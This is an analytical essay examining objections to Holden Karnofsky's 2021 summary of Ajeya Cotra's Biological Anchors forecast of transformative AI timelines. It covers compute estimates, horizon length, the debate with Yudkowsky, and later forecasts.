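# Objections to Holden Karnofsky's 2021 Summary of the "Biological Anchors" AI Forecast

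## What Karnofsky's summary says and how the forecast works

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when AI will transform the world. The forecaster starts with a biological quantity, such as the computation a human brain performs, uses it to estimate the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, set out the method in a 2020 draft report, and "Bio Anchors" now refers to both. Scott Alexander (2022) writes in *Biological Anchors* that the foundation, a large funder of AI safety work, had asked Cotra to find out when human-level AI would arrive.

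The Bio Anchors report runs to over 200 pages with its appendices. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) tries to give laypeople the gist in one blog post. Karnofsky was then co-CEO of Open Philanthropy, which he disclosed in a footnote. The post is part of his "Most Important Century" series, in which he argues that advanced AI could make this century the most important in human history. Four posts in the series summarize hundreds of pages of technical reports, nearly all of them about the year in which transformative AI will arrive. He reasons that the sooner it arrives, the more it matters to think now about how to make the change go well. He called Bio Anchors the most informative forecast he knew of, but trusted it less than an epidemic or climate model because it needs many uncertain assumptions and has little history behind it.

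Cotra's report defines transformative AI as software whose effect on the world is at least as profound as that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky defines it more loosely for lay readers, as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He then concentrates on PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology.

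Cotra's forecast is narrower than either. She asks when a project could afford to train one "transformative model", a single AI model that would have the required impact once people ran many copies of it. This model stands in for whatever mix of systems might actually have that impact. *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), by the research group Epoch AI, suggests reading the forecast date as a soft upper bound, because training one giant model is a brute-force approach.

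### The calculation

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, laid out the calculation in a long comment under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). It goes like this:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Most of the report is about this step, and so is most of the uncertainty.
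2. Reduce that figure for each later year to allow for algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance.
3. Project the price of computing and the largest sum anyone would spend on one training run. Together they give the biggest run that somebody could afford in each year.
4. Find the year in which the budget covers the cost.

Cotra's answer to step 1 is a probability distribution over possible requirements, so step 4 gives a probability for each year. Suppose the largest training run anyone can afford in some future year is equivalent to 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The probability that someone can afford to train a transformative model by then is the share of the distribution below 10³⁴ FLOP.

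The spread in step 1 is where the biology comes in. The human brain is the one existing proof that general intelligence is possible, so Cotra asks how much computation went into making it. That question has no single obvious answer (does the "training" of a brain last one childhood, or the whole of evolution?), and she therefore uses six anchors, each with a weight. Shah explains a weight as the probability that this route is the cheapest one to a transformative model. The weights below are the ones he reported, and the typical FLOP figures are Epoch AI's:

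- **Lifetime, 5%:** the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards; about 10²⁸ FLOP.
- **Short-horizon neural network, 20%:** a brain-scale network that gets a useful training signal after between one second and about 17 minutes of thinking; about 10³² FLOP.
- **Medium-horizon neural network, 30%:** the same network, with a signal after between 17 minutes and 12 days; about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
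- **Long-horizon neural network, 15%:** the same network, with a signal after between 12 days and 32 years; about 10³⁷ FLOP.
- **Genome, 10%:** a model that computes as much per second as a brain but has only as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the human genome has bytes; about 10³³ FLOP.
- **Evolution, 10%:** all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons; about 10⁴¹ FLOP.
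- **None of these, 10%:** every anchor is too low.

Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, whereas Shah gives the short horizon more weight than the long one. Both versions put 65% on the three neural network anchors together. The figures most likely differ because Cotra was still revising them. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter included a warning that the draft's numbers were still changing.

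Combining all this, Cotra got a median of 2052 for the year in which somebody would be able and willing to pay for the training run. Transformative AI could come later than that if data or human feedback ran short or regulation stalled research. It could also come earlier, through a cheaper route or through a model that is superhuman at some things and poor at others. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancel out and rounded the median to 2050. She put the most aggressive plausible median at 2040 and the most conservative at 2080.

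The forecast assumes that computing power is the bottleneck for AI. Karnofsky first wrote that, on this assumption, paying for all the computing would be enough to develop transformative AI. A commenter on the EA Forum, where he had cross-posted the piece, pointed out that a bottleneck is the scarcest input and needn't be the only one. A lab that can spend billions of dollars on computing for a single run can probably also pay for the data and the researchers. Karnofsky accepted that the language was confusing and changed the version on his own blog to say that transformative AI "would (likely) follow". The correction doesn't affect Cotra's report, because she had argued only that the other inputs would probably not be the bottleneck.

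### The figures in the post

Karnofsky reduces step 1 to one case, in which a model ten times the size of a human brain is trained on a task where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of intensive thinking. He includes the factor of ten in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains. He wrote that this training would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world.

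We can roughly check where that sum comes from. Shah cites about 10²³ FLOP and $1 million for the final training run of AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft II. At that price, a million trillion dollars buys 10³⁵ FLOP, which falls between the medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors. The same price puts the short-horizon anchor at a thousand trillion dollars and the lifetime anchor at only $100 billion. So Karnofsky's figure fairly describes the harder cases, but a reader of the post alone would not know that anchors with a lower typical cost carry 65% of the weight in the list above.

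"Ten times the size" is also imprecise. In his footnotes, Karnofsky equates parameters with synapses and gives the brain about 100 trillion synapses, which suggests a model with a thousand trillion parameters. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, instead applies the factor of ten to computation per second, with 10¹⁶ FLOP for the model and 10¹⁵ for the brain. Her central estimate for the model's parameter count is about 300 trillion.

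Karnofsky reports the result as a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. This is close to Cotra's own bottom line at the time, which Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalls as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In the next post of his series, Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines* (2021), set Bio Anchors beside other methods and gave odds of his own:

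| Forecast | By 2036 | By mid-century | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bio Anchors, as Karnofsky reports it | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Karnofsky's own odds | over 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two thirds |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| "Semi-informative priors" | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

The last row comes from a method deliberately limited to three facts about such AI, namely how long people have been trying to build it, how much they have invested, and that they haven't succeeded yet.

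Karnofsky left out much of Bio Anchors to fit it into a blog post. He explains that AI costs more to train on tasks that take longer to attempt, but he omits the formula, which multiplies the entire training cost by the horizon length. He says that the neural network anchors largely determine the result and describes the evolution anchor, but he gives no weights and never names the lifetime and genome anchors. He also says that computing will get cheaper and that budgets will rise to $1 trillion and beyond, but not how fast.

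These are reasonable cuts for the audience, but they conflict somewhat with his main argument for the method. Karnofsky values Bio Anchors because it makes its assumptions explicit, so that people can debate each one separately and test it over time. The post doesn't contain the numbers, so anyone who wants to do that has to go to the report. He was candid about the weak points, including the comparison of models with brains, the cost of a task and the projections of spending, and he warned against treating the forecast as highly reliable. His follow-up for sceptics, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, makes an even more modest claim for the forecast.

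### Which date is the cautious one?

Karnofsky thought Bio Anchors was more likely to be too conservative (predicting transformative AI too late) than too aggressive. He thought somebody might find a far more efficient method than brute-force training, and he was sure that Cotra's treatment of task length erred on the late side. His own best guesses still stayed close to hers because, he said, he intuitively preferred to err on the conservative side in estimates like this.

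This surprised a commenter on the EA Forum. They argued that if the worry is that people won't be ready, the conservative assumption is surely an early date, since it leaves less time to prepare. The commenter recalled a passage in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* about an AI safety conference where some researchers used "conservative" to mean making no wild predictions about AI, while others used it to mean assuming, for safety's sake, that AI could come soon.

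Karnofsky answered that he would use the word the commenter's way in some contexts, but that it can also reasonably mean hesitation to depart from conventional wisdom. He wrote that he has always sympathized with the idea that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to raise the priority of an issue. Asking everyone else to justify ignoring each novel problem would work less well.

The burden of proof is a sensible rule for deciding what deserves attention, but a much weaker reason for changing a probability. If the evidence points to a date before 2055, the best guess should be before 2055, and the burden of proof can be applied later, when someone decides what to do about it. Karnofsky applied it to the estimate itself, and his readers can't tell how much it changed the numbers.

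The odds for 2100 show the problem most clearly. According to Karnofsky, Cotra warns in her report that its forecast is probably too conservative more than 50 years out, which would make the true chance by 2100 higher than 80%. His own figure is two thirds. Some of that gap may come from the other methods he consulted, such as the semi-informative priors, rather than from the burden of proof. The objection is to Karnofsky's judgement and choice of word, and doesn't affect Cotra's calculation. The shading also made little practical difference, because the figure that matters most to anyone preparing for an early arrival, over 10% by 2036, is the same in both sets of odds.

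### Whether anyone could score the forecast

A commenter on the preceding post in the series raised the more basic objection that "transformative AI" is too vague for anyone to say whether a forecast about it came true. This objection applies to both Karnofsky and Cotra.

The commenter objected to each definition in turn. Many things could count as a "qualitatively different future". The comparison with the Industrial Revolution seems more precise, but by that standard transformative AI may already have arrived, because the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, and existing software contributed a good deal to the later growth. Karnofsky also doesn't specify how much PASTA would have to speed up science. Automation could rise from 90% of scientific work to 99% over years, with growth no faster than before.

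Cotra's report also defines transformative AI in a more measurable way, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it wherever it was profitable. With current growth at about 3% a year, that means about 30%. The commenter thought this definition left out too much, because software could lock in bad values for the whole future even in a world that grows at 1% a year, and many people who worry about AI have scenarios like that in mind.

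Karnofsky agreed that the term was vague and "not the kind of thing I think we could just hand to superforecasters", the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. He still thought it pointed at something important, and that most people could get a good idea of what. He noted that Cotra had added a footnote allowing for AI that is transformative without having this effect on growth. On PASTA, he said he believed enough automation would make science dramatically faster than ever before, but conceded that the series doesn't strictly prove it. The commenter wasn't satisfied. Karnofsky's reply doesn't really explain why he would publish the odds of transformative AI arriving by a given year if the concept is too vague for a forecast that someone can later mark right or wrong.

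The vagueness affected a debate four years later, in December 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, opened a thread called *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He charged that Open Philanthropy had let bad timelines control its funding, with Cotra's report as the prime example, and asked for evidence against this. One commenter replied that the report was about transformative AI, which has a specific definition, and that a median of about 2050 for it was still reasonable. The commenter's own median was around 2045. In his retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concluded instead that a timeline centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible".

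Alexander and the commenter are partly talking about different events. Alexander means artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. On the growth definition the commenter has a case, since in 2025 the world economy was growing far more slowly than 30% a year and the forecast's central date of 2050 was still 25 years away. But this defence is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's definition already assumes that people use the software wherever it is profitable, which rules out slow adoption as a reason for a later date. Anyone who defends 2050 under this definition has to believe either that AI able to drive such growth is decades away, or that something other than AI would keep the economy from growing that fast.

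## Whether brains and evolution show how much computing AI needs

Cotra uses three premises to estimate AI's computing needs from biology. The first is that a parameter in a neural network does roughly the same job as a synapse, a connection between two brain cells. The second is that a transformative model would be about ten times as big as a human brain. The third is that anyone who could afford as much computation as evolution used could very probably build transformative AI. Karnofsky repeats all three, so an objection to any of them applies to both authors unless it concerns his wording.

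### Size

Cotra adapts Joe Carlsmith's report on how much computation it takes to match a brain, and Karnofsky uses it to compare AI models with animal brains by size. A house mouse has about 1 trillion synapses, a hundredth of the human number. On this scale, GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, is somewhat smaller than a mouse brain. Karnofsky admits that the required size could be smaller or larger than ten human brains.

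Nobody has shown that a model parameter is equivalent to a synapse, but Karnofsky proposed checking by comparing AI models with animals of the same "size". If the models turn out to be more capable, Bio Anchors may overestimate how big a model has to be. Guille Costa, an intern at Open Philanthropy, had compared AI systems with honeybees and concluded that the systems could do the most impressive things bees do, apparently with about a thousandth of the computation. Karnofsky thought this might mean that the forecast's dates were too late, but noted that bees arguably do a wider range of things than those systems.

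Language models have since made the mismatch much larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, as many as a mouse has synapses, and it writes working software. A mouse can still do plenty that Kimi can't, such as finding food in a field, so the two are hard to compare overall. But the forecast is about AI that automates research, and for that work the synapse comparison greatly understates the models' abilities. By Karnofsky's own test, the size premise probably made the forecast too late.

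### A hundred mice

Karnofsky called GPT-3 the largest language model he knew of, apart from "mixture-of-experts" models, which he set aside in a footnote without saying why. These models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them on each piece of input, so most of their parameters are unused at any moment. A commenter on the EA Forum read in the source linked from the footnote that this design might allow models about a thousand times bigger for the same amount of computation. The commenter asked why it was safe to ignore the design, and suggested that the brain also uses different areas for different tasks.

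Karnofsky answered that the cost of training grows roughly with the square of a model's size, and that a human brain is about 100 times the size of a mouse's. A human-sized model would therefore cost about 10,000 times as much to train as a mouse-sized one, while 100 mouse-sized models would cost only 100 times as much. He expected the 100 small models to be less capable too, since it is hard to imagine dividing an intellectual task among 100 mice so that they do it the way a person would. Another commenter thought even this comparison was generous to the design. In their version, one mouse is an overworked manager who has to email each job to one or two of 99 employees, and the employees can't ask questions or consult each other. The commenter doubted that the design was more than a distraction.

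They were right that a parameter in such a model counts for less, but they misjudged the design's prospects. By 2025 the design was standard among the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them on each token (a word or part of a word). Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its 1 trillion, and Moonshot kept those proportions in Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. Google describes its Gemini 2.5 models as mixtures of experts too, while Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the design of their flagship models.

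The mouse analogy failed because the experts work together, unlike separate animals. Developers train them as parts of one network, and the network picks new experts at each layer, so every expert works on what others have just produced. The thousandfold gain hasn't appeared either, since these models hold only about 20 to 30 times as many parameters as they use at once. The design does make it harder to treat "size" as a single number. Kimi K2 is as big as a mouse brain by total parameters, but only about a thirtieth of that size by the parameters it uses at once. Cotra estimates computation per second and parameter count separately, so this is mostly a problem for Karnofsky's scale of animals.

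### Evolution as an upper limit

Karnofsky calls the evolution anchor very conservative, because machine learning progresses much faster than the trial and error of natural selection. He adds that even if human brains reason in a unique way, a re-run of natural selection should produce that kind of reasoning again. On this anchor alone, Cotra's calculation still gives about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

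The anchor counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Natural selection also depended on bodies, predators, weather and a planet, and re-running it would require simulating all of that in enough detail. In December 2021 a commenter on LessWrong argued that nobody knows how much detail is enough, and that the true total may be too large to be useful for timelines. Another commenter had a similar worry about training data, arguing that researchers don't know what tasks and environments would teach a general intelligence, and that the only safe upper limit might be something like the complete history of life.

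A third commenter replied that money can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on computing for one training run could, for a tenth of that, employ 2,000 professionals at $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect examples. The sceptic answered that this works for easy cases such as translation, but that good data is hardest to make for the tasks that matter most. The 10% probability Cotra gives to "none of these" covers some of this risk.

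So the evolution anchor isn't strictly an upper limit. It is still reasonable to treat it as a large overestimate, because researchers already have gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors and is far less wasteful than random mutation.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2021) made the broadest attack in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue between himself and a series of forecasters, the last of them Open Philanthropy. He was criticizing Cotra's report and the foundation's trust in it, not Karnofsky's summary. He wanted the foundation to discard the estimate, and thought that more anchors or wider error bars couldn't fix it.

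Yudkowsky's first premise is that brains and AI use computation so differently that we can't infer how much one needs from how much the other needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. We can see that this would be absurd because we know something about how brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how they use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks anyone who did know would find comparing the amounts of computation just as futile. For example, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once, while a chip can run a billion steps one after another. Some tasks take little computation when done in sequence but a great deal when done in parallel.

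Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, wrote that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI improved steadily as its power use rose and showed insect-like abilities at about the power an insect brain uses. He thinks computation roughly meets the equivalent conditions. His answer is fair for AI, where more computation has reliably produced better models, but the link to brains is much weaker. It rests on a few rough comparisons with animals, and the one with mice has held up poorly.

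In the December 2025 LessWrong thread, a commenter who broadly defended Bio Anchors raised a narrower version of this objection. To estimate a model's computing needs from a brain's, Cotra has to assume that natural and artificial designs differ by a roughly constant factor across fields at any given time. If cameras and motors fall short of eyes and muscles by a certain factor, neural networks should fall short of brains by a similar one. The commenter found this hard to believe, given how differently these things work, and noted that the only written support for it was one eight-page document.

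They also said it would be more believable with a precise rule for choosing which quantities to compare, many more pairs of artifacts, and a check on whether the gap was equally constant for the technology of 1950 or 2000. It would also help to explain why Cotra matches the size of a brain to the size of a network, rather than matching the computation that goes into training each. This seems to me the best version of the objection, because research could settle it. It concerns Cotra's method, and Karnofsky's post doesn't mention the assumption.

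The second premise is the record of earlier attempts. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the retina that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted human-level AI for around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to reach that speed. They reached it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Later, someone online estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations in total and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also cites "Platt's law", a half-serious rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast, with a median of 2050, fits the rule.

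Karnofsky replied that the match with Platt's law is weaker than it appears. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew several people who had used the same report and arrived at 15 years or less. A commenter fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it predicted a gap of more than 30 years for a forecast made in 2020, but the law fit better once they excluded forecasts for dates after 2100.

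Karnofsky also defended Moravec's 1988 guess of 2010 to 2020. Most people at the time thought AI of this kind was far off, and Karnofsky considered the guess impressive by comparison, even if the right answer turned out to be 2060. The guess looks better still if the answer is before 2030. But Moravec came close partly by luck, because he left out training. At 10 trillion operations a second, the training run for GPT-3 alone would have taken about 1,000 years.

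The third premise is that new methods will make the estimate irrelevant. Yudkowsky argued that AI's arrival date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power AI requires at that level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. Moravec couldn't have known that AI would depend on enormous training runs, and Yudkowsky expected Cotra's figures to be just as inapplicable to whatever came next. He gave mixture-of-experts as an example of a technique that could upset her calculation, though he doubted it would succeed.

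Karnofsky mainly answered that Cotra had already considered routes to AI that need less computing, and that these would only bring the date forward. She had also allowed for gradual improvement in algorithms, though too little. The imaginary Open Philanthropy in Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the related argument that he can't call the estimate predictably too high and also deny that it sets an upper limit. Yudkowsky conceded "some justice" to this and separated two claims: that the estimate gives very little information, and that, on his own view of AI, its dates are too late.

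He still denied that the brute-force route would work. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT, trained with the methods of 2021, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to GPT was a strong contender. Karnofsky's view has held up better so far. The leading models of 2026 are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, and they are far beyond GPT-3. This isn't a clean test of the prediction, because developers have changed the training a good deal since 2021.

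### Bounds instead of a date

A month before that exchange, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build transformative AI through one giant run of blind trial and error. He also accepted that the method ignores factors which are "almost certain to be significant", such as the difficulty of making training data and the chance of a breakthrough in algorithms. What it can do, he argued, is show which probabilities are hard to defend:

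| Transformative AI by | Range Karnofsky found defensible |
| --- | --- |
| 2036 | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | one third to 90% |

Karnofsky reasoned that by 2060, projects will be able to afford nearly the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers will have had 40 years to deal with other obstacles. By 2100, projects could afford even as much computation as evolution used. He thought every case he had heard for 2036 needed several uncertain things to go right.

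An estimate that leaves out known factors can still support Karnofsky's lower bounds on the probability of transformative AI. If a clumsy method would work and people can afford it by 2060, anyone who puts the probability by then below 25% has to explain what would stop them. Even this bound is weak, because it assumes that the method works and that enough data exists. The upper bounds have less support, because to cap the probability for 2036 at 50%, Karnofsky needs to know that no cheap route exists, and the cost of an expensive route doesn't show that. His upper bounds come from informal judgement, including the feeling that transformative AI wasn't "around the corner", though he did say that readers should combine the method with informal reasoning.

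A second difficulty is that "bounding", though a good defence of how Karnofsky used the report, is a weaker defence of the median that Cotra published. Karnofsky believed that Cotra mostly agreed with him about how to use the report, but in a passage he quotes in his reply to Yudkowsky, she says the most reasonable way to read her probabilities is as "a rough central estimate".

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, challenged the 2036 cap at once. In a comment on the bounding post, he wrote that he would be mildly surprised if AI hadn't caused a "point of no return" (after which people can no longer steer the outcome) by 2036, with transformative AI within five years of that point. He saw many separate ways for this to happen, and argued that all of them would have to fail for 2036 to pass without it. Karnofsky answered that people could have listed many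 imaginable paths in 1970 or 1990 too. He added that GPT-3 had been out for over a year, and seemingly nobody had got it to do an economically relevant task much as a human would.

Kokotajlo said his dates came from Cotra's own model with different weights on the anchors, which is strong evidence that the method doesn't produce the cap. Karnofsky then listed developments that would cut his estimate to 15 years or less. One was companies carrying out training runs that could in theory produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Another was digital assistants that handle multi-step tasks about as reliably as a human assistant and are on a trend towards doing the work of top scientists.

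By late 2026 some forecasters were far above the cap. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. These forecasts are hard to reconcile with a probability under 50% for 2036. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI.

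Other forecasters expect AGI much later. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presented a large panel's views on AGI. Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) reports that the panel's median was 2050 for AI that beats top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. That would be well within Karnofsky's cap.

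None of these definitions quite matches that of transformative AI. White-collar work covers more than research but leaves out hands-on laboratory work, and neither kind of AI guarantees economic growth of 30% a year. Differences in definition can't explain why the panel's date is more than 20 years later, because the panel's definition is if anything slightly easier to meet, so the two groups do disagree about the pace of AI.

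Recent results support the group that expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. The panel also answered in April and May, months before METR's estimate. I would no longer call a probability above 50% for 2036 hard to defend, and it may well be more accurate than a lower one.

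### Did the report mislead its funder?

In a December 2025 thread, Yudkowsky extended the argument about the method to funding. He said that Open Philanthropy staff had told him in person that Cotra's report represented the foundation's view, and that views of this kind would decide whether his institute got funding. He wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines and greater fear of disaster had held real power over grants before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He didn't count letting them voice dissent, or a concession such as "10% by 2036", which he compared to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship telling the passengers that the ship has a 10% chance of going down within the week.

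Several commenters said this was wrong about the foundation. One recalled that many staff had expected AI within 30 years and thought grants could do the most good in those scenarios. This commenter had the impression that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. The commenter who worried about constant gaps said one of the foundation's biggest strengths was that it had seen a real chance of AGI within two decades, and worked hard to prepare for it, when nearly everyone thought AGI was far off. Others noted that superforecasters had been much slower than Cotra, and that Yudkowsky's public bets and remarks implied dates around 2028 to 2030, which might prove too early.

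On the other side, a commenter said that all the prize money in the foundation's contest to change its views on AI went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. The model's flexibility also came up again when one commenter remembered adjusting Cotra's spreadsheet to their own beliefs and getting a median of about 2030. Someone replied that if the same anchors can give 2030 or 2050, people must be choosing the parameters to fit an intuition they already have.

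Nobody in the thread produced a breakdown of grants, so the defence rests largely on what insiders remember. Their accounts are still evidence against the claim that a 2050 median determined the funding. Yudkowsky's complaint about publicity is harder to dismiss. Karnofsky recommended Bio Anchors to a wide audience, and its forecast date was probably too late. But in 2021 most of those readers would have guessed a much later date, so the report may have moved them in the right direction, though not far enough.

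## How long a task the model must be trained on

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of experience a model needs, on average, before anyone can tell whether a small change improved it. She measures it in subjective seconds, in each of which a model processes about as much as a person does in one second. When a language model is trained to predict the next word, each prediction can be checked immediately, so its horizon is about one second. If a model had to run a company for a year before anyone could tell whether a change had helped, its horizon could be a year.

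### The formula

In Cotra's report, the cost of training is the product of three terms:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^0.8)

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, about 10¹⁶ FLOP for a transformative model (ten times Cotra's figure for the brain). H is the horizon length. The last term is the number of training examples, which depends on the number of parameters, P, and a constant, K, that Cotra estimates from existing models. A model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples. In her 2022 update, Cotra noted that in newer research the number of examples grows in direct proportion to the number of parameters, so that model would need ten times as many.

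Training cost is proportional to H, so the choice of H can greatly change the estimate. A week has 604,800 seconds, so moving from a one-second horizon to a one-week horizon multiplies the cost by about 600,000, or 5.8 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With the same model and number of examples, a run that costs $1 billion at a one-second horizon would cost about $600 trillion at a one-week horizon.

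Cotra split the plausible horizons "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000:

| Anchor | Horizon length | Median horizon | Median training cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

Her text gives 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but this must be a mistake, because a median of one year only fits a lower end of 12 days. Epoch AI's compute estimate is ten times higher for the short anchor and ten times lower for the long one. Dividing and multiplying the medium anchor's figure by exactly 1,000 would give 3 × 10³¹ and 3 × 10³⁷, so the two sets of figures were probably just rounded in different directions.

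### "Task type"

Karnofsky summarized this as "task type" and reported that the technical reviewers of Bio Anchors found it the most contentious part of the analysis. He asks readers to consider how long a person would need to do a task. Telling a cat from a dog takes a second, a logic puzzle takes several minutes, and a scientific paper can take months. A million tries at an hour-long task cost far more than a million tries at a one-second task.

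He then adds that a model may be able to do a long task after training only on its short steps. A model that gets a million tries at reading a partly finished essay and writing a good next sentence could write a whole essay by repeating that step, without ever being trained on whole essays. If scientific research can be split up in the same way, a short horizon may be enough. If it can't, developers have to pay for training on a huge number of attempts at entire projects.

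Karnofsky's term "task type" is a reasonable simplification, but it doesn't distinguish the length of a task from the wait for useful feedback. A game of Dota, a team battle game, takes about 20 minutes by Cotra's figures, yet OpenAI trained a very strong player with a horizon of only about two minutes. The player was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy. A long wait also doesn't always require much more computation. If a model makes a decision in an hour and the consequences take a year, developers don't have to run the model throughout that year. Cotra distinguishes these cases, so the problem is only with Karnofsky's wording.

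### Why the horizon might be long

Cotra's main argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would meet problems that weren't in its training data. AI systems had needed vastly more practice than people do. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, and GPT-3 read for the equivalent of about 3,000 years. Researchers hadn't made gradient descent much more efficient in decades of use, so they would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, which the field calls meta-learning.

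The horizon is long because finding out which of two models learns better requires giving each something to learn and waiting for the result. Natural selection did this over generations that lasted months or years, and Cotra took that length of time as her naive default.

Meta-learning of this kind had little success by 2020, which might seem to count against Cotra's argument. She replied with an estimate that training a network of at least 3 billion parameters to learn new video games as quickly as a person, with a one-hour horizon, would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million. That was far more than anyone had spent on the problem.

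Even a small share of long examples greatly increases the compute needed for training. If 1% of the examples last a year and the rest last a second, the average horizon is about 3.7 days, and the run takes over 300,000 times as much compute as one with only one-second examples. Cotra also tried a model in which a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to skills ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%, and nobody knew which was closer to the truth.

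Planning raises a similar difficulty. *Beyond the last horizon*, by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), gives founding a company and leading a political campaign as examples of tasks that an AI can't practise a billion times a day. Playing a ten-hour video game a billion times would take ten billion hours. The group also describes how an early-2025 version of Anthropic's model Claude played Pokémon. It wandered for hours through levels that a person finishes in minutes, forgot where it was and got stuck in loops. Each move is easy, so being good at the short steps wasn't enough.

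### Why that may be far too demanding

Karnofsky reports that some technical reviewers thought the most important tasks, and perhaps all of them, belong at the end of the range that needs the least compute for training. He didn't name the reviewers or give their reasons.

Cotra's own report has the best list of reasons why a model might not need to be trained on long tasks. People can reward behaviour that tends to work out well later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing their teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, just as someone who has learned the rules of addition can add numbers of any length. The long part of a task may also be simple enough to learn from very few examples.

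She expected such tricks to need years of accumulated know-how, and thought they were more likely to bring the horizon down to a few minutes in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She also wrote that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time. She left this out of her forecast, so by her own reasoning its later dates are too cautious.

In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* ("OOM" is short for order of magnitude), Kokotajlo (2021) argued indirectly against the long horizons. He imagined that computers had become a trillion times faster in 2016, and asked what developers could have built by 2020. A project like AlphaStar would then have used 10³⁵ FLOP. One of his five proposals was a game-playing AI the size of a human brain, trained on the 30,000 games in the online store Steam and on the text of the internet. Another was a "bureaucracy" of calls to a giant language model,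 in which some calls break a task into parts, others do the parts and others combine the results.

Kokotajlo put the chance that all this would produce something transformative at 90%, or 99% before he allowed for other people's views. Cotra's distribution gives about 50% at 10³⁵ FLOP. Her median for the long anchor is 1,000 times higher than 10³⁵ FLOP, so anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's 90% has almost ruled out the long anchor.

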